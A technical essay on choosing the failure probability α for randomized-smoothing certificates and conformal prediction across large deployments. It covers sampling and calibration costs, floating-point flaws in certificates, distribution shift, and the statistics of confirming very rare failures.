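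Increasing the radius requires far more copies than reducing α. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of 4σ at α = 0.001 takes roughly 100,000 copies, though their formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ would take 24 million, 110 times as many as the formula gives for 4σ, while making α a million times smaller would triple the number.

Most images don't reach the limit, and α has little effect on their certified radius either. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies fall in the picked class and σ = 0.25, the radius is about 0.573 at α = 10⁻³ and 0.564 at α = 10⁻⁹. According to Voráček, the width of a confidence interval for p is roughly proportional to √(log(1/α)/n), so an operator can keep the width constant by increasing n in proportion to log(1/α). By that rule, restoring this image's radius to 0.573 at α = 10⁻⁹ would take three times as many copies, but it would actually take about 3.8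 times as many.

By the same rule, halving the width takes four times as many copies. Voráček measured about this ratio on CIFAR-10. With α = 0.001, one of his methods needed 47,215 copies on average to narrow the interval to 0.02 and 199,771 to narrow it to 0.01.

### Why certified accuracy barely changes

Cohen and colleagues varied α on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and found that certified accuracy is "not very sensitive" to it. This is because, under the formulas, a smaller α only slightly raises the share of an image's copies that must fall in the picked class. With 100,000 copies, a certified radius of at least 0.5 requires 97.87% at α = 10⁻³ and 98.00% at α = 10⁻⁹. Only images between these two percentages lose their certificate at that radius, and there are probably few of them.

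The exception is close to the largest possible radius. At σ = 0.25, that limit falls from 0.953 to 0.883, so CERTIFY can't certify any image at a radius of 0.9 unless the operator adds copies. The operator could also raise σ by 8% to restore the limit, but more noise makes the classifier less accurate. In the ImageNet experiments, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 57%.

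Voráček also calls the role of α "rather minor" for Gaussian noise, and negligible for methods that measure a perturbation by the sum of its pixel changes. In one experiment, he divided α between a bound on the top class and a bound on the runner-up. How he divided it made no significant difference, and the extra bound increased the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61 (with σ = 1).

It is therefore practical for an operator using smoothing to make a guarantee about a whole deployment. To keep the chance of any false certificate among a million at or below 5%, the union bound requires α = 5 × 10⁻⁸. Keeping the limit on the certified radius at 3.81σ then takes about 243,000 copies per query, or about 343,000 for a deployment of a billion queries.

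The image-matching system that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2026 would also benefit from a smaller α. Its average radius suggests that it uses 5,000 copies with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.001. If so, lowering α to 10⁻⁹ would reduce the largest radius from 0.299 to 0.264, and using 15,000 copies would restore it. A platform that issued 100,000 certificates a day would then average at most one false certificate in 27 years, instead of up to 100 a day.

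### Paying for the copies

Certification takes most of the computation. One ImageNet certificate takes 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card, so a million take about 3.5 years. With 243,000 copies per query, a million would take about 8.5 years. A service certifying a million queries a day would need about 1,300 such cards at α = 0.001 and 3,800 at α = 10⁻⁹.

Much of this work is unnecessary if the operator only needs to know whether an image withstands perturbations up to a fixed size. In Voráček's example, a class has a true probability of 0.5 and the question is whether it exceeds 0.4. With 1,000 copies, the chance of a wrong conclusion is only about 2 in a billion, so the other 99,000 copies of a standard run add almost nothing.

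*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses this in a staged procedure that starts with 100 copies and draws 120,000 in a fourth stage only if the earlier stages are inconclusive. The procedure also stops early if an upper bound on p shows that further sampling is unlikely to help. On CIFAR-10, with a target radius of 0.25 and σ = 0.25, 75% of attempts by an ordinary smoothed network ended after the first 100 copies, and only 3% reached the last stage. The procedure used about 20 times fewer copies than a fixed 100,000. The reduction was 34-fold for a network trained to answer more consistently under noise and 55-fold for an ensemble of ten networks, which averages their outputs.

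The savings shrink at larger radii. At a target of 0.75, the single networks needed only five to six times fewer copies, because 100 copies are too few to prove so large a radius even if they all get the same label. The first stage can then only identify inputs with no realistic chance of reaching the target.

Dividing α between the four stages costs some extra copies. Horváth and colleagues prove how many the last stage needs to match the largest radius of CERTIFY with n copies:

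n × (1 + ln 4 / ln(1/α)).

This is 20% more than n at α = 10⁻³ but only 7% more at 10⁻⁹. But a very small α requires a larger first stage. At α = 10⁻⁹, 100 unanimous copies prove a radius of only 0.212, below the target of 0.25, while 128 would be enough.

If a 20-fold saving carried over to ImageNet, a million queries at α = 0.001 would take one 2019 card about two months instead of 3.5 years. This is a guess, because the measured savings come from CIFAR-10 and depend on the network and the radius.

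Voráček goes further and lets the procedure stop at almost any point. He uses confidence sequences, which are series of confidence intervals. With probability at least 1 − α, every interval in the series contains the true p, so the operator can check the result as often as needed and stop once the answer is clear.

For each candidate value of p, one of his constructions simulates a gambler who bets on whether the next noisy copy will fall in the picked class, at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. If the candidate is correct, the chance that the gambler ever multiplies the starting money by 1/α is at most α, so the procedure rules out any candidate for which this happens.

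This shows why the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. An α of 10⁻³ requires the gambler to turn $1 into $1,000, and an α of 10⁻⁹ requires $1 billion, but winnings compound. A gambler who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and bets the best fraction of their money at even odds, will typically reach $1,000 after about 340 tosses and $1 billion after about 1,030.

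On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the betting method needed 531 copies on average, compared with 1,976 for the staged procedure. At radius 2, it needed 2,130 instead of 4,623. The advantage depends on the network. After Voráček retrained the network, the betting method averaged 2,206 copies to the staged procedure's 4,150 at radius 0.5, and 3,932 to 4,760 at radius 2. Computing time fell proportionally less than the number of copies, from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds per image in the first comparison.

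These are averages over ordinary test images. An image can take a very large number of copies to decide if its p is almost exactly the value required for the target radius. An attacker could send such images to waste computing time, so a public service would presumably need a limit on copies, after which it abstains.

Operators can also save computation when they change the model. The method in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* gives a compressed network the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low − ζ), where ζ is an upper limit on how often its predictions differ from the original's. For an ImageNet network stored at lower numerical precision, ζ averaged 0.006, which would reduce the radius by about 2.6% if p_low were 0.9. Because the rate of disagreement is close to zero, estimating it takes relatively few copies, and certification was up to 4.1 times faster than certifying the compressed network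 from scratch.

However, if the original certificate can be false with probability α and the estimate of ζ can be wrong with probability α_ζ, the new certificate can be false with probability up to α + α_ζ. The method also works only for images the operator has already certified, so it doesn't help with new queries.

A better classifier can increase the radius more than extra noisy copies can. In a modelled example by Horváth and colleagues, an ensemble of 50 networks increased the expected radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many noisy copies with one network increased it by 28%. The ensemble's gain is many times the reduction in radius that a smaller α causes.

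### One labelled example is not enough for a rare miss

Gazin and colleagues note that conformal intervals cover the whole number line if α is below 1/(n_cal + 1), because even the highest calibration score is then too low to serve as the threshold. Finite intervals require at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples.

| α | Largest radius with 100,000 noisy copies | Noisy copies for a radius of 3.81σ | Minimum number of calibration examples |
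|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.81σ | 100,000 | 999 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.64σ | 200,000 | 999,999 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.53σ | 300,000 | 999,999,999 |

Calibration examples also take more work to obtain than noisy copies. A computer makes a noisy copy by adding random numbers to an image, but each calibration example needs a true answer. If a person took one minute to check each answer and worked 2,000 hours a year, a million answers would take about eight years and a billion would take more than 8,000. For house prices, the operator would have to wait for a million sales to get a million answers.

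Conformal prediction lets the operator build a calibration set once and reuse it for many queries, each of which needs only one run of the model. Smoothing requires running the model on noisy copies of every new query. For moderate values of α, conformal prediction can easily take less compute.

Conformal prediction also has a logarithmic price, but for confidence in the calibration set rather than for a low miss rate. Suppose the operator uses the highest calibration score as the threshold and wants the long-run miss rate to be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. For independent data, the rate exceeds α only if every calibration score falls among the lowest 1 − α of all possible scores, which has probability (1 − α)^n_cal. The operator therefore needs about

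n_cal ≈ ln(1/δ)/α.

With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 300 examples are needed. Cutting δ to 0.00005 raises that to about 990, while cutting α to 0.00001 instead raises it to about 300,000.

### Covering every query

An operator may want to promise that none of m new queries will produce a miss. The most cautious finite threshold is again the highest calibration score, and the promise holds if none of the queries' true answers scores above it.

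The probability follows from exchangeability. Together, there are n_cal + m scores, and if none tie, the highest is equally likely to belong to any of the calibration examples or queries. All m queries are covered exactly when it belongs to a calibration example, so

P(no misses) = n_cal/(n_cal + m).

To cover all m queries together with probability at least 1 − δ, the operator needs n_cal ≥ m(1 − δ)/δ calibration examples. At 95% probability, a million queries therefore require 19 million examples, and 1,000 examples are enough for only 52 queries.

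The union bound gives nearly the same answer. The operator would run the ordinary method at level δ/m for each query, an approach that Gazin and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Vovk. They note that the sets become trivial if m > δ(n_cal + 1). For a million queries and δ = 0.05, avoiding this requires 19,999,999 calibration examples, only about a million more than the exact calculation requires.

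Lee and colleagues consider another approach, which divides the calibration examples into batches of m and treats each batch as a single example. It becomes trivial if n_cal < m(1/δ − 1), which again gives a minimum of 19 million examples. The figures match because, with 19 batches of a million, the threshold is the highest score in any batch, which is also the highest calibration score overall. No method that takes its threshold from the calibration scores can improve on this figure, because no higher score is available.

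Collecting 19 million labelled examples for this guarantee is not worthwhile, because labelling the million queries directly would take a nineteenth of the work. In smoothing, the same guarantee is a 95% probability of no false certificate among a million queries, and it requires 2.4 times the usual number of noisy copies.

### Permitting a few misses

The price falls steeply once the operator accepts some misses. With the highest calibration score as the threshold, more than j queries are missed only if the j + 1 highest of all the scores belong to queries. The probability is

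m/(n_cal + m) × (m − 1)/(n_cal + m − 1) × … × (m − j)/(n_cal + m − j).

The table shows how many examples keep this probability at or below 5% for a million queries.

| Misses allowed in a million queries | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19,000,000 |
| 1 | 3,500,000 |
| 10 | 313,000 |
| 100 | 30,100 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 |

Accepting a single miss reduces the number of examples required by more than 15 million. Each further tenfold increase in allowed misses cuts that number by about a factor of ten. The requirement again scales as 1/α, where α is now the share of misses the operator is willing to accept.

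For this reason, researchers often aim to limit the false coverage proportion, the share of issued sets that miss, with high probability.

The simplest adjustment uses Markov's inequality and needs only the average. If the operator runs the ordinary method at level δα, the expected false coverage proportion is at most δα, and therefore

P(false coverage proportion ≥ α) ≤ δα/α = δ.

With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the level is 0.0005, and the method needs 1,999 calibration examples to return anything informative. In the table's last row, about 300 are enough for practically the same goal. Using Markov's inequality requires more examples because it allows for the worst possible distribution of misses, such as one where the sets usually miss nothing and occasionally miss exactly 1% of the answers. The actual distribution is much less extreme.

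The adjustment also makes the sets larger than necessary. At level 0.0005, a million queries produce at most 500 misses on average, although the operator only wanted to keep misses at or below 10,000 in nearly every deployment. With only 1,000 calibration examples, Markov's inequality gives trivial sets. The exact distribution lets the operator use the 996th smallest score, which gives about 5,000 misses per million on average and keeps the long-run rate at or below 1% with probability above 95%.

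Gazin and colleagues show how to find such a level for any number of queries. Their method ranks each new true answer's score among the calibration scores, counting from the top, and divides the rank by n_cal + 1. To allow at most 10,000 misses in a million queries, the operator simulates these values for a million queries and picks a level that the 10,001st smallest value exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ.

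### What users lose

Even with unlimited calibration data, a smaller α would make the answers less useful. A conformal set that contains every possible answer never misses, and a smoothed classifier that always abstains never makes an error, but neither helps a user.

How fast the sets grow depends on the model's largest errors. In the house-price example, the range extended $40,000 either side of the prediction at α = 0.1. If the errors followed a normal distribution, that distance would grow to about $80,000 at α = 0.001, $119,000 at 10⁻⁶ and $149,000 at 10⁻⁹. A buyer might still find a range of $80,000 either side useful for a $300,000 house.

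But large errors may be much more common than a normal distribution implies. If the chance of an error larger than x fell in proportion to 1/x², reducing α from 0.1 to 0.001 would widen the margin tenfold, to $400,000. The range for the same house would run from below zero to $700,000. The operator can't know beforehand which case applies, because a small calibration set contains few large errors. The operator could assume a normal distribution instead of collecting more data, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

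A smaller α makes a classifier's prediction sets larger, which leaves the user more possibilities to rule out. A doctor who receives two possible diagnoses can order a test to decide between them, but a list of forty is little better than no list. When a conformal filter is applied to a language model's claims, a smaller α removes more of them, so users get less information.

In smoothing, users lose much less from a smaller α. With 100,000 copies of an image, CERTIFY abstains unless about 50.5% of the copies fall in the picked class at α = 10⁻³, or about 50.95% at α = 10⁻⁹. Images whose share falls between these thresholds would have received a radius close to zero anyway.

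PREDICT uses far fewer copies and is more sensitive to α. With 100 copies split between two classes, it requires the leading class to have at least 67 votes at α = 10⁻³ and 81 at α = 10⁻⁹. With 10,000 copies, the required share rises only from about 51.7% to 53.1%.

Cohen and colleagues measured abstention rates at α = 0.001 that are roughly proportional to how far the required share lies above one half. If this also holds at smaller α, cutting α to 10⁻⁹ would raise abstentions on ImageNet from 12% to about 22% with 100 copies, and from 1% to 2% with 10,000. Out of a million queries, about 220,000 would go unanswered in the first case and about 20,000 in the second.

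More copies reduce abstentions but make users wait longer. On the 2019 hardware, a prediction with 10,000 copies would have taken 11 to 15 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for 100. A service could still answer most users quickly by trying 100 copies first and drawing more only after an abstention, dividing α between the attempts.

For conformal prediction, Gazin and colleagues describe how an operator can start from what users need. The operator chooses the largest acceptable margin, L, and calculates the corresponding α from the calibration scores:

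α(L) = (1 + number of calibration scores above L)/(n_cal + 1).

Suppose that buyers have no use for a range that extends more than $25,000 either side of the prediction, and that 300 of 1,000 calibration errors exceed this margin. Then α(L) is 301/1,001, or about 30%. Because the operator chose this α after seeing the data, the ordinary guarantee doesn't apply, but the bound of Gazin and colleagues holds for all values of α at once. With 90% probability, it limits misses to about 336,000 in a million queries. An operator who finds this unacceptable needs a more accurate model, because more calibration data would only make the estimate of the same errors more precise.

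## Whether a very small α can be trusted

With randomized smoothing, an operator can cut α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ by using about three times as much computation. According to the proof, at most one query in a billion would then end in a false certificate. But the proof depends on assumptions, and the chance that one of them is false may be far larger than 10⁻⁹.

### Adding the chance that an assumption is false

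Let ε be the probability that at least one assumption behind the guarantee is false. A failure happens either while all the assumptions are true, which has probability at most α, or while one is false, which has probability at most ε. Therefore

P(failure) ≤ α + ε.

ε describes how sure a well-informed person can be about the system, so no formula gives its value. Suppose an engineer has reviewed the certification program and thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it contains a serious bug. The limit on the failure probability is then 0.0011 at α = 10⁻³ and 0.000101 at α = 10⁻⁶. Cutting α further to 10⁻⁹ lowers the limit by only about 1%.

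A bug of this kind affects all queries together, so over a whole deployment ε enters the two usual limits differently:

P(at least one failure) ≤ Nα + ε,

E[number of failures] ≤ Nα + Nε.

With a million queries, α = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 10⁻⁴, the chance of any failure is at most 0.11%, and most of that bound comes from α. The average number of failures is at most about 100, and almost all of that bound comes from the bug. An operator who wants no failures at all therefore gains from lowering α until Nα is well below ε, but the benefit to the average number stops much earlier, once α is below ε.

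### Certificates that rounding makes false

The smoothing proof assumes that the noise is exactly Gaussian, that the noisy copies are independent, and that the computer calculates with real numbers. It also assumes that the base classifier has no memory. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give the example of a classifier that returns class 0 for its first million calls and class 1 after that. A certificate issued early on would no longer be valid after the switch. An operator who replaces the model without withdrawing old certificates creates the same problem.

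Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds away the rest. When a program adds noise to a pixel, the rounded sum can retain a trace of the pixel's original value.

Voráček and Hein built a classifier that detects this trace. It takes a single brightness value x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result equals x. In exact arithmetic every number would pass this test. On a computer, practically all noisy copies of 210/255 pass, but only 46% of noisy copies of 0 do. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 at 210/255 and class 0 at 0, which is 0.82 away. Yet with 100,000 copies, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the standard bound certifies that the class stays the same within a radius of 1.9 around 210/255.

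A smaller α would hardly help. At 10⁻⁹ the certified radius would still be about 1.76. α would have to fall below roughly 10⁻²²⁰⁰ for the certificate to be true, according to the formula for the largest radius that n copies support.

The trick also works for images, where the classifier can check every pixel against a stored picture. Voráček and Hein used it to build a classifier with 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, at a radius of 3 and α = 0.001. Yet each of those images has a perturbation of size 1 or less that changes the classifier's answer. They point out that a dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to get perfect certificates on a known or leaked test set and normal behavior on everything else.

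The theory fails here because it relies on similar images sharing possible noisy copies. Normally, a noisy copy of one image could also have come from a slightly different image, so the votes around the first carry information about the second. In floating-point arithmetic, this overlap can almost disappear. Voráček and Hein estimate that for many CIFAR-10 images, there is a barely different image that has at most a 2 in 10 million chance of sharing any given noisy copy of the original. Among 100,000 noisy copies of the original, there would probably be none that the second image could also produce.

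Ordinary networks aren't designed to detect rounding traces, and Voráček and Hein found no substantial effect on the ones they tested. In their main comparison, on 500 CIFAR-10 images, standard smoothing and a corrected version had certified accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of each other. An operator who trained the network in good faith can therefore reasonably expect rounding to cause few false certificates, if any. But this is a judgment about ε, and the comparison cannot support a figure like 10⁻⁹. An auditor who receives someone else's network has even less evidence.

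### The repair and its remaining error

In the corrected version, the network receives noisy images rounded to a fixed grid of brightness levels. The program calculates the probability of each level in advance with exact arithmetic, then samples levels directly using random 64-bit integers, so it never adds Gaussian noise. For the single-pixel classifier above, the procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct.

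A 64-bit integer can't reproduce the probabilities exactly. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, Voráček and Hein show that the chance of drawing at least one value wrongly is at most about 4 in a million. They call this negligible, which is true for α = 0.001, but the bound is about 4,000 times as large as α when α = 10⁻⁹.

In this case the operator can eliminate the error by having the program detect the few integers that might give a wrong level and count any copy containing one as a vote against the certified class. The only remaining assumption about the noise is that the random bits behave like fair coin tosses. This is still an assumption because software generators compute their bits from a starting value, but it is a much weaker one.

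### A disputed attack

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) used rounding errors to attack certificates directly. For each image, they looked for a perturbation just inside the certified radius and then tried 1,000 tiny variations of it. They reported that the attack succeeded on up to 21.11% of images of handwritten zeros and ones against smoothing with α = 0.1%.

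Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and offered two explanations. Jin and colleagues apparently judged the smoothed classifier's answer by a simple majority among noisy copies, which can be wrong by chance. They also tried many candidates per image, which made at least one such error more likely.

Some arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose that after a perturbation, the smoothed classifier still favours the right class, which wins 60% of noisy copies. In a vote among 100 copies, the wrong class would win about 1.7% of the time, so about 17 of 1,000 such perturbations would look like successful attacks. With 10,000 copies per vote, practically none would.

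The reported rates follow this pattern. The 21.11% success rate comes from the highest noise level with 100 copies. At the same noise level with 10,000 copies, the rate fell to 4.79%, even though more copies support larger radii, which should make an attack easier. At the lowest noise level with 10,000 copies, the attack succeeded on one image in 2,115, which is within the 0.1% that α allows. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to smoothing's own failure probability. Sampling error probably explains most of their result against smoothing, though rounding could have made a small contribution.

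Their attacks on other certificates don't have this weakness, because those certificates involve no sampling. In one test, they found small perturbations that changed a network's answer for 9,671 digits, then used an exact verification program to check whether perturbations that small could change the answer. For 1,531 digits (15.8%), the program returned the wrong result, that they couldn't. The stated failure probability of these methods is zero, so the whole failure rate came from ε.

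The damage may still be slight. In one of the examples, against a linear classifier, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the perturbation was smaller only in the thirteenth decimal place. Anyone who could make that perturbation could also make one just outside the radius. The single-pixel classifier is a more serious case, because its certified radius is more than twice the true distance.

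### What a shift in the queries costs

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which fails whenever new queries differ systematically from the calibration examples. Statisticians can still bound how much a given departure may reduce coverage. They measure the departure by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. If 1% of new queries are of a kind that never occurred during calibration and the rest are distributed as before, the distance is 0.01.

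Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on the loss. For independent data and the ordinary split method, it is

lost coverage ≤ 2/(n_cal + 1) × (sum of the distances between each calibration example's distribution and the new query's).

When all calibration examples come from one distribution and the query from another, a simpler limit applies. As *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows, the loss is then at most the distance d between the two, so

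P(miss) ≤ α + d.

The loss can come close to this limit. In the earlier example of converted barns, the share of barns among the queries rose from 5% to 20%, a distance of 0.15, and the miss rate rose by about 14 percentage points. If the new queries are easier, the loss can be much smaller, or the miss rate can even fall.

Suppose that a shift lowers coverage by one percentage point. At α = 10⁻⁶, the operator expected at most one miss per million queries on average but may get 10,001. At α = 10⁻³, the figure would have been 11,000. Reaching the smaller α took about a million labelled examples instead of 999 and lowered the limit on misses by 9%. Barber and colleagues note that an added loss matters a great deal when α is extremely low. They also give a bound that multiplies α instead of adding to it, but it needs stronger assumptions about how the data depart from exchangeability.

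A shift of one percentage point is mild compared with those in their experiments. They predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, using an ordinary conformal method with a 90% target. Coverage was 85.2%. When they shuffled the same data into random order, which restores exchangeability, coverage was 89.9%, so drift over time accounted for nearly the whole shortfall. In a second experiment, they used counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the 2020 US presidential vote in all other counties, and coverage fell to 74.3%. Over a million queries, these rates would produce 148,000 misses in the first experiment and 257,000 in the second, instead of 100,000.

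Barber and colleagues address drift by giving recent examples more weight. In the electricity experiment, each example counted for 1% less than the next newer one, and coverage rose to 89.0%. However, this weighting limits how small α can be. With those weights, all past examples together count for less than 99 full-weight examples, however many there are, so the prediction interval is infinite for any α below 1%.

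Slower discounting would permit a smaller α but rely on older data. Barber and colleagues bound the loss when the distribution moves by at most a fixed distance with each observation. Their bound, combined with the need for finite intervals, implies that the distribution may move by at most α²/2 per observation if the possible loss is to be no larger than α. That limit is 0.005 at α = 0.1, which many applications could plausibly meet. At α = 10⁻⁶ it is 5 × 10⁻¹³, and it seems very hard to justify a claim that data on house prices or patients are that stable.

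Measuring the shift is also difficult. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the two distributions' densities, and develops substitutes. Newer methods still have the added term in their guarantees. The guarantee in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) allows misses with probability up to 2α plus twice the average distance between the earlier data and the new query.

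An operator can detect a large rise in the miss rate by checking outcomes. If the rate has risen from one in a million to 1%, a few hundred labelled queries will almost certainly reveal it. But if a shift triples the rate to three in a million, the operator will need outcomes for millions of queries to notice.

### The rule of three

If the assumptions are doubtful, an operator might try to confirm a tiny failure rate by testing the finished system. Suppose that n independent queries produce no failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

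(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows how long a service would take to collect enough failure-free queries, with ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025 as the highest volume.

| Failure rate to confirm | Clean queries needed | Time at a million queries a day | Time at 2.5 billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
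| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3 days | 2 minutes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 8 years | 29 hours |

A single failure raises the last requirement from 3 billion to about 4.7 billion. Replacing the model restarts the count, because the old version's record is weak evidence about the new one's rare failures.

A very large service could confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ in little more than a day, using about three billion queries. But the people or programs that sent those queries would already have relied on the answers. If the system actually failed once in a million queries, about 3,000 of those answers would have been failures. A careful operator could stop much sooner, because at that rate the first failure would very likely appear within three million queries.

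All this requires someone to notice failures. If the operator learns of only a fraction f of them, the upper limit becomes 3/(fn). With one failure in a hundred reported, confirming a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes 300 billion queries without a report. Almost nobody sees the failures of smoothing certificates, so f is close to zero, and years without a reported failure would be almost no evidence that α is very small.

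The queries must also be independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* warns that repeated outputs of a deployed model may be correlated, for instance through shared model state, which may make uncertainty estimates too optimistic. If queries fail in batches of 1,000, three billion clean queries amount to only three million separate trials, which support a limit of 10⁻⁶.

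### The argument about ultra-reliable software

Software engineers faced this problem long before machine learning became common. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that statistical testing can't establish failure rates as low as life-critical software needs. Under the rule of three, a claim of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 342 years.

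Multiplying the failure rates of two separately written programs is valid only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can justify assuming this. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, or α = 10⁻¹⁰ in the notation used here. But programmers may make the same mistakes on the same difficult cases, and ruling this out by experiment at such low rates would take as long as testing the combined system. The chance that the programs share a fault is ε.

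In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that combining testing with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps but is not enough to establish ultrahigh dependability. They also noted that if nothing is known beforehand about a system's failure rate, a system that has run for some period without failure has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

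By the same reasoning, if every value of p is equally likely at the start, then after n clean queries the chance that the next m are also clean is about n/(n + m). For a 95% chance that the next million queries are clean, the operator first needs 19 million clean ones. Conformal prediction needs the same number of examples for a 95% chance of covering all of the next million queries, because both methods require 19 past examples for each future query.

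The argument applies less strictly to a large online service than to an aircraft, because the service quickly accumulates billions of queries and most of its failures are survivable. It applies in full when a single failure would be catastrophic, because the operator would then need the evidence before launch, and the traffic that could supply it comes only after launch.

### Looking where failures are likely

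A test needs fewer trials if the tester knows where failures are likely. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tried this on school mathematics with three small language models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. ("Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or a failure rate of 10⁻⁵.) They varied the names and numbers in nine word problems to get roughly 100,000 versions of each. A model answered each version several times, and its most frequent answer counted as its final one.

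The errors were concentrated on a few input values. In a problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when a ratio involved one cup of water, which the model needlessly converted into teaspoons.

Kim and colleagues use importance sampling, which tests failure-prone inputs more often than they would normally occur and then corrects the estimate for the difference. Suppose one value appears in 5% of questions and causes nearly all errors. A tester can put it in half of the test questions, ten times its normal share, and count each resulting error as a tenth of an error. The estimate is still right on average, and it is based on almost ten times as many errors from the same number of questions.

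The method finds such values by starting with random questions, noting which ones the model gets wrong, and shifting the sampling towards the values in those questions. It repeats this for ten rounds. Between 10% and 50% of the sampling stays uniform so that the method keeps testing other values.

In the best case, for Gemini, the method needed 156 times fewer inferences than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. On another problem, where the same model's errors were more frequent and more spread out, it didn't reduce the number of inferences. Most of the reductions were more than twofold. They grew with the number of answers per vote, because voting removes random slips and leaves the repeatable errors. Kim and colleagues caution that the method may help less when a model answers only once, which is how most services work.

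The resulting estimates are precise enough to separate models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On one problem, with votes among 16 answers, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of questions and Qwen on 0.0614%. In a test of 1,000 questions, gpt-oss-20b would make no errors 78% of the time and Qwen 54%, so a tester could easily see no difference. Over a million questions, gpt-oss-20b would be expected to fail 254 times and Qwen 614 times.

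The method is much less informative about rates far below these. For models that made no errors in a million trials on a problem, Kim and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.00053% at 99% confidence, which is low enough for five nines but 5,300 times too high for 10⁻⁹. The search also adjusts its sampling only when a round produces failures. A model that fails once in a billion questions would get through ten rounds of 100,000 questions without an error 99.9% of the time, leaving the tester with uniform sampling and the rule of three.

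A search that finds some failures can still miss others. Once it concentrates on the fraction 2/7, it samples everything else less often and may never find a second, rarer weakness. The estimate would then be too low and its confidence interval misleadingly narrow. Kim and colleagues could check for this because they ran the models on every version of each problem. The same check isn't possible for a public deployment, since nobody can list every question people will ask.

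Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the questions. They sample answers from a model altered to misbehave, then reweight them. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of harmful output of around 10⁻⁴. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

In principle, reweighting can estimate much smaller probabilities. If a harmful answer has a probability of 10⁻⁷ in the original model and 1% in the altered model, 500 samples from the altered model will contain about five, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵, and the estimate will be 10⁻⁷. But the original model might also give a different harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, which the altered model is no more likely to give. The 500 samples would almost certainly miss that answer, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 11. Checking an estimate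 of 10⁻⁷ by ordinary sampling would take tens of millions of answers to that one request.

Such an estimate also covers only a single request. To cover a whole deployment, a developer would need a forecast of the requests that users will send, such as the rough one by Jones and colleagues.

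## How to choose α for a population

The proofs behind per-query guarantees hold for any α between 0 and 1, so they don't determine which value to choose. Angelopoulos and colleagues call α a "user-specified error level". Someone who sends a single query can pick a value that feels safe, but an operator serving a population of users has to decide how many failures would be acceptable, or how likely a deployment without failures should be, and calculate α from that.

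### Three targets for one system

A system that answers 10 million queries a day for two years answers N = 7.3 × 10⁹ queries in total. With α = 0.001, the usual value in smoothing research, it could have up to 10,000 failures a day on average. If the operator wants at most one failure a day, α has to be 10⁻⁷. For at most ten failures in the whole two years, α has to be 10/(7.3 × 10⁹), or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹.

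The operator might instead want a 99% chance of no failures at all. The union bound limits the chance of any failure to Nα, so the operator can divide δ, the deployment-wide failure probability, by the number of queries:

α = δ/N = 0.01/(7.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹².

This is a Bonferroni correction across queries. If failures were independent, α could be only 0.5% larger.

| Target | α | Limit on the average number of failures in two years | Noisy copies per query for a radius of 3.81σ | Minimum number of calibration examples |
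|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual research value) | 10⁻³ | 7.3 million | 100,000 | 999 |
| One failure a day | 10⁻⁷ | 730 | 233,000 | 10 million |
| Ten failures in two years | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 10 | 295,000 | 730 million |
| 99% chance of no failures | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 395,000 | 730 billion |

Smoothing can reach all of these values of α. Certifying every query would occupy about 12,700 2019-type graphics cards at α = 0.001 and about 50,000 at α = 1.4 × 10⁻¹².

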